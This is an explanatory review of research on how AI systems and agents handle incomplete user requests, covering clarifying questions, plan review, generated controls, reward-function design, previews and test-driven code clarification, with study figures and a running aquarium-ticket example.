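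Participants said the selection also made checking easier. When ChatGPT returned a whole revised text, they had to search all of it for unwanted changes, which one participant called "basically impossible". DirectGPT highlighted what had changed. Masson and colleagues did not plant errors, so they can't say whether people would have caught more with DirectGPT.

The tasks also gave participants a target to reproduce, so the study shows that pointing helps people express what they already want, but doesn't test whether it helps them decide what they want. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes removed a smiley face's eyes when asked to remove its nose. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, so the advantage of pointing might shrink.

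Even without a residency field designed in advance, pointing could have helped the teacher if the agent had displayed the aquarium's price list and let the teacher select the rows that applied.

A model can also create the controls, which is another way around the designer's limited foresight. Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Prompt Middleware*, built a system that does this for requests for explanations. If a user pastes in a spreadsheet formula and asks what it does, one model might generate options for the level of detail, the parts to focus on and the user's purpose in learning about it. It also selects an initial value for each, and a second model answers immediately. A user who wants to repair the formula can change the purpose from "applying" to "troubleshooting", and the answer updates. This avoids the barrier that Chen and colleagues found, because the user gets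 a result before filling in anything.

Sixteen knowledge workers tried these generated controls and a fixed set that stayed the same for every request. They did three tasks with each version, with up to seven minutes per task. They preferred the generated controls, which they said made it easier to provide context and encouraged them to explore and reflect on the task. They also rated the generated controls slightly more demanding, with an average of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (generated controls more demanding) to 7 (fixed controls more demanding), where 4 meant no difference. Participants had trouble predicting how a generated option would change the answer.

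Drosos and colleagues didn't include an ordinary chat condition in the experiment because an earlier survey of 38 employees had shown a strong desire for more control. The results therefore can't show whether either set of controls produces more complete requests than a chat box. The comparison between the two sets of controls relied on participants' own ratings. *Promptions helps make AI prompting more precise with dynamic UI controls* describes a free framework, since released by Microsoft and based on this research, that lets developers add such controls to their own products.

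When a model generates the controls, it has to identify which details matter. It might offer the teacher a residency option if it has learned that public attractions often charge different prices depending on where visitors live. Reading the price list would give it a much better reason to offer one, which suggests generating some controls during the task and not only at the start. Even then, if the model had preselected "state residents", the teacher would have to notice the option and change it.

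### Who fills in the missing details?

Two studies from 2026 tested structured prompts on models without involving ordinary users. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short prompts with versions rewritten using a checklist that covered the model's role or rules, the context, and the format of the answer. Eight tasks on three chatbots gave 24 outputs for each kind of prompt. On a scale from 0 to 8, the short prompts averaged 5.67, the checklist prompts 7.50, and a third version, in which the model asked questions first, 6.67.

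The rewritten prompts contained many details that the researchers made up and that a checklist would not supply. "Plan a vacation in Europe" became a request for a seven-day trip for two adults on about $2,500, with art, vegetarian-friendly food and no driving. "Generate code for user input" became a request for a program that checks whether a word or phrase is a palindrome. A real traveller might read the word "context" and still forget to mention that they can't drive. The study shows that answers improve when someone adds relevant information, but not that a checklist gets people to add it. The people who ran the tests also scored the answers, and they knew which prompt had produced each one.

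*Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026) tested a longer template with eight fields, including purpose, audience, timing and tone. Three models each carried out 60 tasks in each of three languages, with four versions of each prompt, producing 2,160 outputs. Another copy of one of those models scored how well each output matched the user's intent, from 1 to 5. The hand-written template scored higher than a simple prompt in Chinese (4.61 compared with 4.34), but lower in English (4.23 compared with 4.49) and Japanese (4.44 compared with 4.64).

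These scores are hard to interpret because the standard changed with the prompt. The judge checked answers to the structured prompts against all eight fields, but for a simple prompt it guessed what the user probably wanted, so an answer could not fail on a condition missing from that guess. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by grading both answers against the same complete request. Peng acknowledges the difference in standards. Peng is also affiliated with the company whose tool the study used.

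That tool can also write the specification. In one condition, a model expanded a single sentence into about 1,000 words covering all eight fields, and the results matched intent about as well as those from the hand-written template. But no user reviewed the expanded prompts, so the added details were the model's guesses. If the teacher's question were expanded the same way, it would look much more complete, but it might well still assume that all the visitors live in the state.

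### A full specification that is wrong

People can also carefully fill in every field themselves and still specify something they don't want. The clearest evidence comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. A person states the goal by writing a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Unlike a request in ordinary language, a reward function is unambiguous.

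Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a simple game. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the goal is for it to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants were in effect filling in a form with four fields, choosing one number for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

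More than half of the participants (53%) chose numbers that failed to encode the task, even though they could train agents and watch the results before submitting their final answer. Booth (2024) calls the setting trivial in her doctoral thesis, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*. When the food and water were in neighboring corners, 83% of the reward functions worked, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The positions changed at random whenever a participant trained a new agent, so someone could see a reward function succeed in one layout without learning that it would fail in another.

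One participant's choices show how sensible entries can combine badly:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1.0 |

The participant reasonably ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best and being both as worst. But the program adds up rewards over time, and an agent that stays beside the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 at every step. If it goes for food, it risks becoming thirsty far from the water and losing a point for each step it is both hungry and thirsty. With these numbers, the best strategy is to drink forever and never eat.

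Most participants (83%) made similar judgments about how good each state was, but only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate. Giving 1 point for each step when the agent wasn't hungry, and nothing otherwise, would have stated the goal exactly. All the available learning methods could work with that rule, but 97% of participants added something to it, usually to guide the agent toward the goal.

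The failure rate doesn't apply to chatbots, because a language model can often interpret a clumsy instruction correctly, whereas a program given a reward function maximizes it literally. But the cause of those failures could easily arise with sliders and menus, because a user may choose each setting sensibly without knowing how the system will combine them. The participants who struggled to predict the effects of generated controls had a mild version of this problem.

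*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should treat a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, not as the full definition. The function is most informative about the situations the designer had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, the system should consider which other goals could have led the designer to write the same function, and avoid actions that would be bad under some of them. Booth and colleagues regard their own results as support for this approach.

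An agent could read the aquarium form in the same way. It would take the missing residency field to mean only that the form's designer had not thought of residency, not that the teacher would accept any answer.

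## When should an AI ask clarifying questions, and what do the answers add?

An agent that treats the missing residency field as unknown can ask the teacher about it. A *clarifying question* like this is meant to settle an open detail before or during the work. It can also raise a condition the user would not have thought to mention. But answering takes time, and the answers to many possible questions would not change the result.

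### Weighing a question against its cost

The classic rule for when to ask comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a *mixed-initiative* interface, either the user or the system can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and drafted an appointment.

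Let *G* be the goal that the system suspects the user has, and *p* the probability of *G* given the evidence. Let *u* be the value of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, where *A* stands for acting, *D* for asking (dialog) and ¬*G* for the case where the user doesn't have the goal. The expected values are:

- acting: *p* · *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*A*, ¬*G*)
- asking: *p* · *u*(*D*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*D*, ¬*G*)

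The value of doing nothing has a formula of the same form, and the system picks the option with the highest value. Typically it should act when *p* is high, do nothing when *p* is low, and ask in between. The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut would need a higher *p* before opening one. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

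An agent that already has a task faces a simpler version of this choice, because it only has to decide whether to rely on an assumption. Let *p* now be the probability that the assumption is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *C* the cost of interrupting the user. If an answer would always expose a wrong assumption in time, the agent should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*.

The left side is the expected loss that the answer would prevent.

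In the aquarium example, suppose (with invented numbers) that the agent is about to buy the 56 tickets and thinks there is an 80% chance that all the children live in the state. If they don't, the surcharge and the delay at the entrance will cost the equivalent of $120. Checking the school's records will take $5 worth of the teacher's time. The expected loss from not asking is 0.2 × $120 = $24, which is more than $5, so the agent should ask. It would have to be about 96% sure (1 − 5/120) to buy without asking.

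When the agent is only looking up a price, a wrong assumption might cost $2, because the teacher can correct it and ask for a new total. The expected loss is then 40 cents, so the agent should give the price and state its assumption.

A badly worded question may not expose the error, so a more realistic rule multiplies the left side by *k*, the chance that the answer reveals a wrong assumption. "How many of the 50 children live in the state?" might have a *k* of 0.95, which would make it worth $22.80. "Is there anything else I should know?" is as weak a prompt as a form's "Anything else?" field. If its *k* were 0.1, it would be worth $2.40, less than the cost of answering it.

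A system that is unsure what the user wants can show the options instead of guessing or asking a question. When LookOut couldn't identify the exact time of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and let the user choose. The agent could similarly show the resident and non-resident prices side by side.

The rule also requires the agent to recognize that it is making an assumption. If it takes residency for granted, *p* is effectively 1 and no question is worth asking. When Wen and colleagues gave three research agents queries with details removed, every agent most often answered without any sign of having noticed a gap. When agents did notice one, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

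In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may have noticed mainly the more serious gaps. The main reason to state an assumption is to let a user correct it, but the experiment had no user. The share of citations that supported the agents' claims did not fall significantly, so someone who checked only the sources would probably not have noticed that the answer addressed the wrong question.

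### What makes a question worth asking

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) use four criteria in *Ask Less, Ask Better* to judge a question's value: the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't find it with its tools, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. A question about residency meets all four, but one about the ticket price fails the second because the agent can look it up on the aquarium's website.

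The designer also has to choose how people will answer. Fixed options are quick to pick from and remind people of possibilities, but they can leave out the right answer. An open question accepts any answer but requires more thought and typing. The AI can also present a concrete case and ask whether it is acceptable, which suits people who haven't yet worked out their criteria.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared these forms in a study of 388 people. The topics were which online articles a participant would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. One group of 86 wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Another 241 spent five minutes answering GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for them to judge. The rest labelled existing articles.

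Participants then judged a new set of articles, situations or addresses. GPT-4 read what each person had written and estimated how likely that person was to say yes to each item. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. This measures completeness better than word count does, because leaving out an important condition should make the predictions worse.

Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs on all three topics, although the bread experiment was too small to establish a difference. The other forms usually did better too. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and they found judging cases or answering yes or no especially easy.

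For email addresses, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than when it had no information about the participant. This could be chance, but some people had stated rules that they didn't hold. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". That person could easily state a rule, but needed to see an example to discover that it was wrong.

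Li and colleagues also checked whether the conversation with GPT-4 had changed people's preferences. It apparently had not, since those who answered questions judged the new items much as those who had written paragraphs did. The groups had only 19 to 31 people each, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer model would probably ask better questions, but it might also infer more from a paragraph.

### When questions do harm

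In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people use a search page to research topics such as a trip to Bellevue, Washington. The page sometimes showed a question with clickable answers. Experts wrote both good and poor questions, and people in a pilot study confirmed their quality. A good question asked which Bellevue the person meant, while a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

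| Questions shown during the search | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | Relevant pages found per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.7 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 1.9 |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 1.7 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 2.0 |

The satisfaction ratings suggest that a poor question is worse than none, but the evidence is weak. Individual ratings varied by about a point around these averages, and the paper reports no statistically significant differences in satisfaction. People who saw only poor questions also found relevant pages slightly faster than people who saw none, perhaps because they mostly ignored the questions.

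People found the fewest relevant pages per minute, an average of 1.2 to 1.4, when a question appeared after every search, regardless of the question's quality. They found more relevant pages in total, but their sessions took much longer.

*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, found that good questions improved both search performance and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones did harm. The two studies disagree about middling questions.

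People may tolerate many questions if the questions seem to be helping. In an online product search tested in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), participants were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average. Some of their answers were wrong, which is another reason *k* is less than 1.

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has shown clarifying questions to ordinary users. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people used these questions than across Bing as a whole. The paper describes this comparison as not fully representative. People choose whether to click on a question, and those who do may differ from other users or be looking for different things.

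Satisfaction is also an unreliable guide to whether the questions worked, as the experiment by Zheng and colleagues showed.

### Asking before or during the work

A question at the start prevents wasted work, but the agent may not yet know what to ask. In the aquarium task, the best time to ask is after the agent reads the price list and before it buys the tickets.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the agent normally needed with full instructions. The information arrived as a scripted message, such as a user mentioning that the file should be in a different format. The agents could not ask for it, so the results show how much the information helped at each point, not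 how well the agents ask questions.

The experiment used four models and more than 6,000 runs. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The MCP-Atlas tasks are short and use online tools, and the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are repairs to real software. "Goal" means the agent didn't know exactly what to produce, "input" that it didn't know which data to use, and "constraint" that it lacked a rule the result had to follow.

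| When the information arrived | Goal (MCP-Atlas) | Input (MCP-Atlas) | Goal (SWE-Bench Pro) | Constraint (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| After 10% of the steps | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
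| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as those that had it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. An agent that chose the wrong tools in its first few steps had little chance to recover.

In the software repairs, supplying the information even 90% of the way through led to more successes than withholding it, probably because an agent can still rewrite code it has just written. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. Each figure in the table is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences between rows mean little. A third set of tasks, which simulated office work, was so hard that agents mostly failed even with full instructions.

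For a product designer, the results favor confirming the goal almost immediately, but they don't support forbidding late questions, especially before the agent does something irreversible.

Gulati and colleagues also observed when agents chose to ask questions. Three models each completed 100 sessions of the simulated office work with a simulated user who could supply the missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded less often, in 3% of sessions compared with 11%. Other differences between the models could explain that gap, and these models are no longer current.

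### How many questions to allow

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a limit on questions would make agents more selective. Eight models handled shopping and customer-service requests from simulated users, who began with a general goal and revealed further details only when asked. Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

The researchers wanted to measure how much attention the questions demanded, not just how many there were. They gave each conversation a cost by adding up, over all its questions,

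1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10).

Here *r* is a score from 0 to 20 for how easy the question is to read and answer, and *v* is a score from 0 to 10 for how much it is worth asking. A language model assigned both scores. A question with an *r* of 16 has a cost of 1.3 units if *v* is 9, and 1.8 if *v* is 4.

Two people then compared pairs of conversations that had the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the one with the higher cost to be more tiring 75% of the time. Low-value questions accounted for most of this, while question length made little difference. But they were reading transcripts, and someone who had to answer the questions might feel differently.

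| Limit on questions | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 80% |

The paper also reports that agents with these limits kept 86 to 94% of their total task score. These percentages look better than the figures in the table because they include what the agents could achieve without asking anything. Unlimited questions added only about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and limiting agents to one question lost half of that gain.

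Questions beyond the third still helped, but only by 1.8 points per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. Whether they are worth asking depends on *C* in the decision rule. Someone who would give up two points of quality to save one unit of attention should prefer a limit of three, while someone with a lot at stake might not want a limit. In the aquarium example, the purchase justifies a question that the price lookup does not, so one fixed limit would not suit both.

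Telling agents to ask sparingly was much less effective than a limit, reducing the cost by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues also had agents review each question before sending it and check it against a record of what the user had already said. With the same limits, this reduced the cost by a further 13% with little loss of quality. Agents that reviewed their questions without the record removed valuable ones about as often as poor ones.

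The models differed widely in how much they gained from asking. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

In the shopping tasks, failing to discover what customers wanted was a bigger problem than asking too much. The simulated customers had an average of 7.1 unstated requirements, and agents discovered only 31.1% of them even with unlimited questions. An agent can therefore ask only sensible questions and still miss most of what the customer wants. A measure that scores only the questions an agent asks won't detect this.

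Benchmarks have begun to count both unnecessary questions and failures to ask for needed help as mistakes. HiL-Bench (2026) penalizes agents for both, according to Gulati and colleagues. For coding agents, *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method that generates a wide range of questions, then keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. It compares this with Edwards and Schuster's "Ask or Assume?" (2026), which leaves the decision about asking to the model, and reports that such methods often miss necessary questions. With a limit of five questions, *CONTRA* struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones on all four coding agents tested. These results come from a paper presenting a competing method, and they cover only one benchmark.

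Simulated users make these experiments affordable, but their behavior affects the results. In one test with GPT-6-Astra and a limit of one question, reviewing questions raised the score by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions. Nobody knows which kind of user is more realistic. Like the simulated user in the test by Laban and colleagues, these users also have complete requirements from the start, and they don't get bored.

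### Why models answer when they should ask

Developers often train chat models on people's ratings of single replies, which can discourage the models from asking questions. Suppose a rater compares two responses to "Write a toast for Taylor". One is a finished toast, and the other asks what the occasion is. The toast already looks useful, while the question interrupts the user and its benefit will only appear in the next reply, which the rater never sees. A model trained on many such ratings will learn to guess, even if most users would prefer the result they could get by answering a question first.

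In ordinary conversation, people continually check that they have understood each other, a process linguists call *grounding*. Raters who judge a single reply give little credit for these checks, because a misunderstanding often becomes visible only later.

The agents that Wen and colleagues tested stayed silent, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment didn't compare training methods. Not all models ask too little; GPT-5.2 is an exception. Even a model with the right incentive can fail to notice that information is missing.

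One remedy is to judge a reply by how the rest of the conversation goes. CollabLLM (2025) uses simulated conversations to train models when to ask and when to answer. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions, more than any other method shown. It chose correctly between asking and answering on 84% of all instructions, including complete ones that needed no question. Some methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how often they chose correctly, so training a model to ask more often isn't enough.

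Long tasks are harder to train for. Wen and colleagues argue that an agent has to learn which gaps it can fill by searching and which only the user can fill. Training examples that combine a long research task with the right question at the right moment are hard to get.

Recent models seem to ask better questions. In the customer-service tests, GPT-6-Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much from their questions per unit of attention as any of the other six models. The older Grok 4.3 scored well without asking but ranked sixth in how much it gained from its questions. Coding products such as Claude Code and OpenHands can also ask for clarification during a task, but *CONTRA* reports that its own method found more of the necessary questions than either product when run on the same model.

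## Do plans and written records of goals catch misunderstandings before work starts?

In *plan review*, the system restates the request as a series of steps, and the user compares them with what they meant before approving, editing or rejecting them. The plan can expose a misunderstanding that the system hasn't detected, whereas a clarifying question depends on the system detecting that a detail is unclear.

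*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the agent asks a question if the request seems unclear, then displays a numbered plan in ordinary language. The user can rewrite a step or type a comment, and the agent starts only when they accept the plan. The work can take from minutes to hours, so correcting a misreading at this point takes much less time than correcting it afterwards.

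Mozannar and colleagues also expect plans to prompt users to share knowledge they would not have put in a request. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the first step in its plan is to find one on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger can change that step. Like a field on a form, the step can remind them of a relevant fact they might not have recalled on their own.

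### Assumptions that a plan leaves out

A plan for the aquarium task might have four steps: find the ticket page, look up the child and adult prices, multiply them by 50 and six, and report the total. The teacher would rightly approve all four. The agent hasn't seen the price list yet, so it has no reason to mention residency. It makes the assumption about residency later, when it picks a row from the list.

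Magentic-UI's plans were short, with a median of two steps on three of four benchmarks. A longer plan might help, but only if the agent could predict which details would matter.

A very similar error occurred when 12 people tried the prototype. One of their tasks was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. While looking up prices, the agent assumed that one participant did not live in Washington State. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted the answer anyway. A plan written in advance could have named the website, but it could not have mentioned the residency rule.

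### When a flawed plan looks right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review on a larger scale, with 248 people recruited online. About half could edit the agent's plan before the agent started, and the others had to accept it. Within each half, some participants approved or corrected each action as the agent worked, and the rest let it run unattended. The agent, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. Its original plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

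The table covers the two groups whose agents ran unattended. The trust figures show how many of the people who could not edit the plan expected it to produce a correct result.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results, no editing | Correct results, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% |
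| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Return flight | Correct | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% |

On average, people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so their trust had almost nothing to do with whether a plan was sound. He and colleagues attribute this to how plausible the plans looked. Even the flawed ones had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant left most plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

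These figures somewhat understate how well people reviewed plans. The flawed plan for the credit card payment still produced the right result 78% of the time, so trusting it was often reasonable. The currency plan always failed, but its flaw had little to do with the user's intent. It put both trades in one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped a trade. Comparing the plan with the request would not have revealed the problem, because the plan included both trades. To catch it, users had to remember a rule from the tutorial about how the agent read its plans.

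Editing the plans did not reliably help. Across all four groups, it significantly improved results on the currency task, where some people split the faulty step in two, but significantly worsened results on the alarm task, where the plan had been correct. The average quality of the plans also fell slightly. Participants used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. Some had complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have removed details that the agent needed.

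People who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans. Their lower confidence did not make them better at telling good plans from bad ones.

Reviewing a plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out, as the trip to Japan shows. The plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants who checked each action got the right result 22 or 23% of the time, compared with 3 to 6% for those who let the agent run. Across the experiment, 235 of 717 tasks with a high-quality plan still ended in a wrong result. In almost half of those failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong detail, as the teacher's agent did with the ticket prices.

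Participants were carrying out someone else's instructions and earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. People spending their own money would probably read more carefully. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. A current model would make fewer planning errors, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

### Planning as the work goes on

Users need a way to revise the plan if important details emerge during the work. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor in which a researcher and an agent share a list of steps. The researcher can assign steps to either of them, run one step at a time, correct its output and then change the remaining steps. In the aquarium task, the teacher could run the price lookup, see two sets of prices, and add a step for counting the children from out of state.

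Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one task from their own projects and a chatbot with the same underlying agent for another. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chatbot. Their ratings of ease of use and the usefulness of the results did not differ significantly. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed with Cocoa, added 12 and deleted four, so they accepted most of the agent's proposals as written.

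Participants often changed the plan because of what they saw in an earlier result. One repeated a search for papers to cover their preferred publications, then updated the later steps to match. Others stopped after a step to check its output because an error there would have spoiled everything that followed.

Participants spent 34% of the session passively reading output when they used Cocoa and 54% when they used the chatbot. They may have checked Cocoa's output just as much, because they spent more time editing it (15% compared with 3%), and editing involves reading. Feng and colleagues did not plant errors, so we can't tell from the study which system helped people catch more. Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week in their own work and kept more steps for themselves, especially those involving strategy, writing or close reading.

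The test of Magentic-UI produced a larger effect, but with simulated users. The agent answered 30.3% of 162 difficult research questions correctly on its own, and 51.9% with help from a language model playing the user. The simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each question. It commented on the agent's plan, helped when the agent got stuck, and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The gain therefore shows that a well-informed helper is useful, but we can't tell how much of it came from reviewing the plan.

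The 12 real users often edited plans to add personal preferences, and found this easy. But several thought the plans were wordy, and three complained that the agent had ignored their changes. One user said they were "generally quite lenient on the plans" because they didn't yet know how the system worked. This is a problem for plan review in general, because new users, who have the most to learn from a plan, are also the least able to judge it.

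Some people can't judge a plan because they haven't decided what they want. In *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to design an interface for planning a trip and another for moving to a new city. All 12 started with a basic idea and refined it after seeing a first result. An early draft may be more useful than a careful plan for details that Ram and colleagues would call indeterminate.

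Commercial products offer several versions of plan review. OpenAI's Deep Research asks questions before it starts, and Google's Deep Research writes a new plan if the user comments on the first one. Feng and colleagues point out that such research tools don't let the user intervene once the work begins. For programmers, GitHub Copilot Workspace provided a plan they could edit directly. Many coding agents also have a *plan mode*, in which the agent reads the code and proposes changes but doesn't edit any files until the programmer approves.

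The studies of Plan-Then-Execute, Magentic-UI and Cocoa did not involve programming, so they are only indirect evidence about plan modes. Programmers may review plans better than the participants did because they know their own code. But a plan to change a large program can hide far more decisions than a plan to set an alarm.

### Previews before the request is sent

A preview can appear even earlier than a plan, while the user is still typing. Designers call this *feedforward*, which means showing users what an action will do before they take it. In *Feedforward in Generative AI*, Min and Xia (2025) designed previews for several kinds of AI product.

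Their chatbot shows an outline of the likely answer and a miniature page indicating its length when the user pauses while typing. If the outline shows that the model has misunderstood a term, the user can clarify it before sending the prompt. They can also delete a topic from the outline or drag the edge of the miniature page to ask for more detail. In a document editor, a formality slider displays sample phrases as the writer moves it, so they can see how formal the text will be. Such previews would also help with the generated controls that Drosos and colleagues tested, whose effects participants found hard to predict.

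Another design previews the operations the software will perform. If someone asks a shopping site for linen couches, the site might filter the current list, run a new search or create an entirely new list, and the preview shows which. For an agent that browses the web, extra cursors on the page mark where it will click next, and the user can drag one elsewhere.

Min and Xia present these as ideas for discussion and did not test them with users. An outline might well catch a misunderstood topic or an answer of the wrong length. It is less likely to catch the teacher's problem, because the heading "total ticket price" would fit even if the total used the wrong prices.

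### Tests as a specification

Programmers can also describe what they want through examples. A *test* pairs an input with the output the program should produce. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that uses tests to clarify what a programmer means.

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that accepts "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder has a language model write many candidate programs and tests, then asks the programmer about one of the tests, such as whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the programmer wants exactly two sequences, the answer is no, and TiCoder discards every candidate that accepts that string. Without the question, the programmer might never have noticed that the request was ambiguous.

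TiCoder chooses the test that best divides the candidates. If *P* of them pass a test and *F* fail it, the test's score is

min(*P*, *F*) / max(*P*, *F*).

A test that five candidates pass and five fail scores 1, because either answer eliminates half of them. If nine pass and one fails, the score is 1/9. A test that all of them pass scores 0, because confirming it would eliminate none of them.

This rule spares the programmer many pointless questions, but it can't expose an assumption that all the candidate programs share. If every program written for the teacher used resident prices, they would all give the same result on a test about a child from another state, so TiCoder would rank that test last.

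Fifteen programmers used three versions of the tool, with a different task for each version. They saw five programs, at most one of which was correct, and had to identify the correct one or say that there wasn't one. The first version only displayed the programs. The second began by asking whether two tests were right, and the third by asking for the expected output of two tests. Both then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers.

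| Average result | No tests | Confirm or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Cognitive load (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Confirming tests significantly improved people's judgement, but the improvement from supplying outputs could be due to chance. Both versions significantly reduced the mental effort people reported, and neither significantly changed the time taken.

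Part of the benefit probably came from having fewer programs to read, since correct answers left only three or four of the original five. The researchers also chose tests that would catch at least one faulty program, and they made sure participants understood each task. The study is therefore strong evidence that good examples help programmers check code when they already know what it should do, but it doesn't test whether examples help people work out what they want.

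People also made more mistakes when they had to supply an answer than when they had to confirm one. One task asked for the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the correct answer is 0. Everyone who saw that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply it wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had suggested it. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards the correct program along with any others that don't match that answer.

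In a larger experiment, a simulated user answered every question correctly. On 427 short programming problems, the success rate of GPT-4-32k rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after one answer and to 83.7% after five. Putting one correct test in the prompt raised it to 78.3%. TiCoder does better because it runs each program and removes those that fail, whereas a model can still write code that fails a test in its prompt.

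### Written specifications that last

In *specification-first development*, the programmer writes or approves a description of what a whole program should do, and an AI system builds the program from it. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sheepdog game whose author wrote 27 requirements, including that the flock should scatter when frightened.

TiCoder is encouraging for this approach, but it dealt with single short functions that take a few minutes to check, so it doesn't establish much about whole products. A long specification still contains only what the author or the model thought to include, and the models that Yang and colleagues tested followed each requirement less reliably as the list grew. Running a test for each requirement, as TiCoder does, would help with requirements the model fails to follow, but not with those missing from the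 specification.

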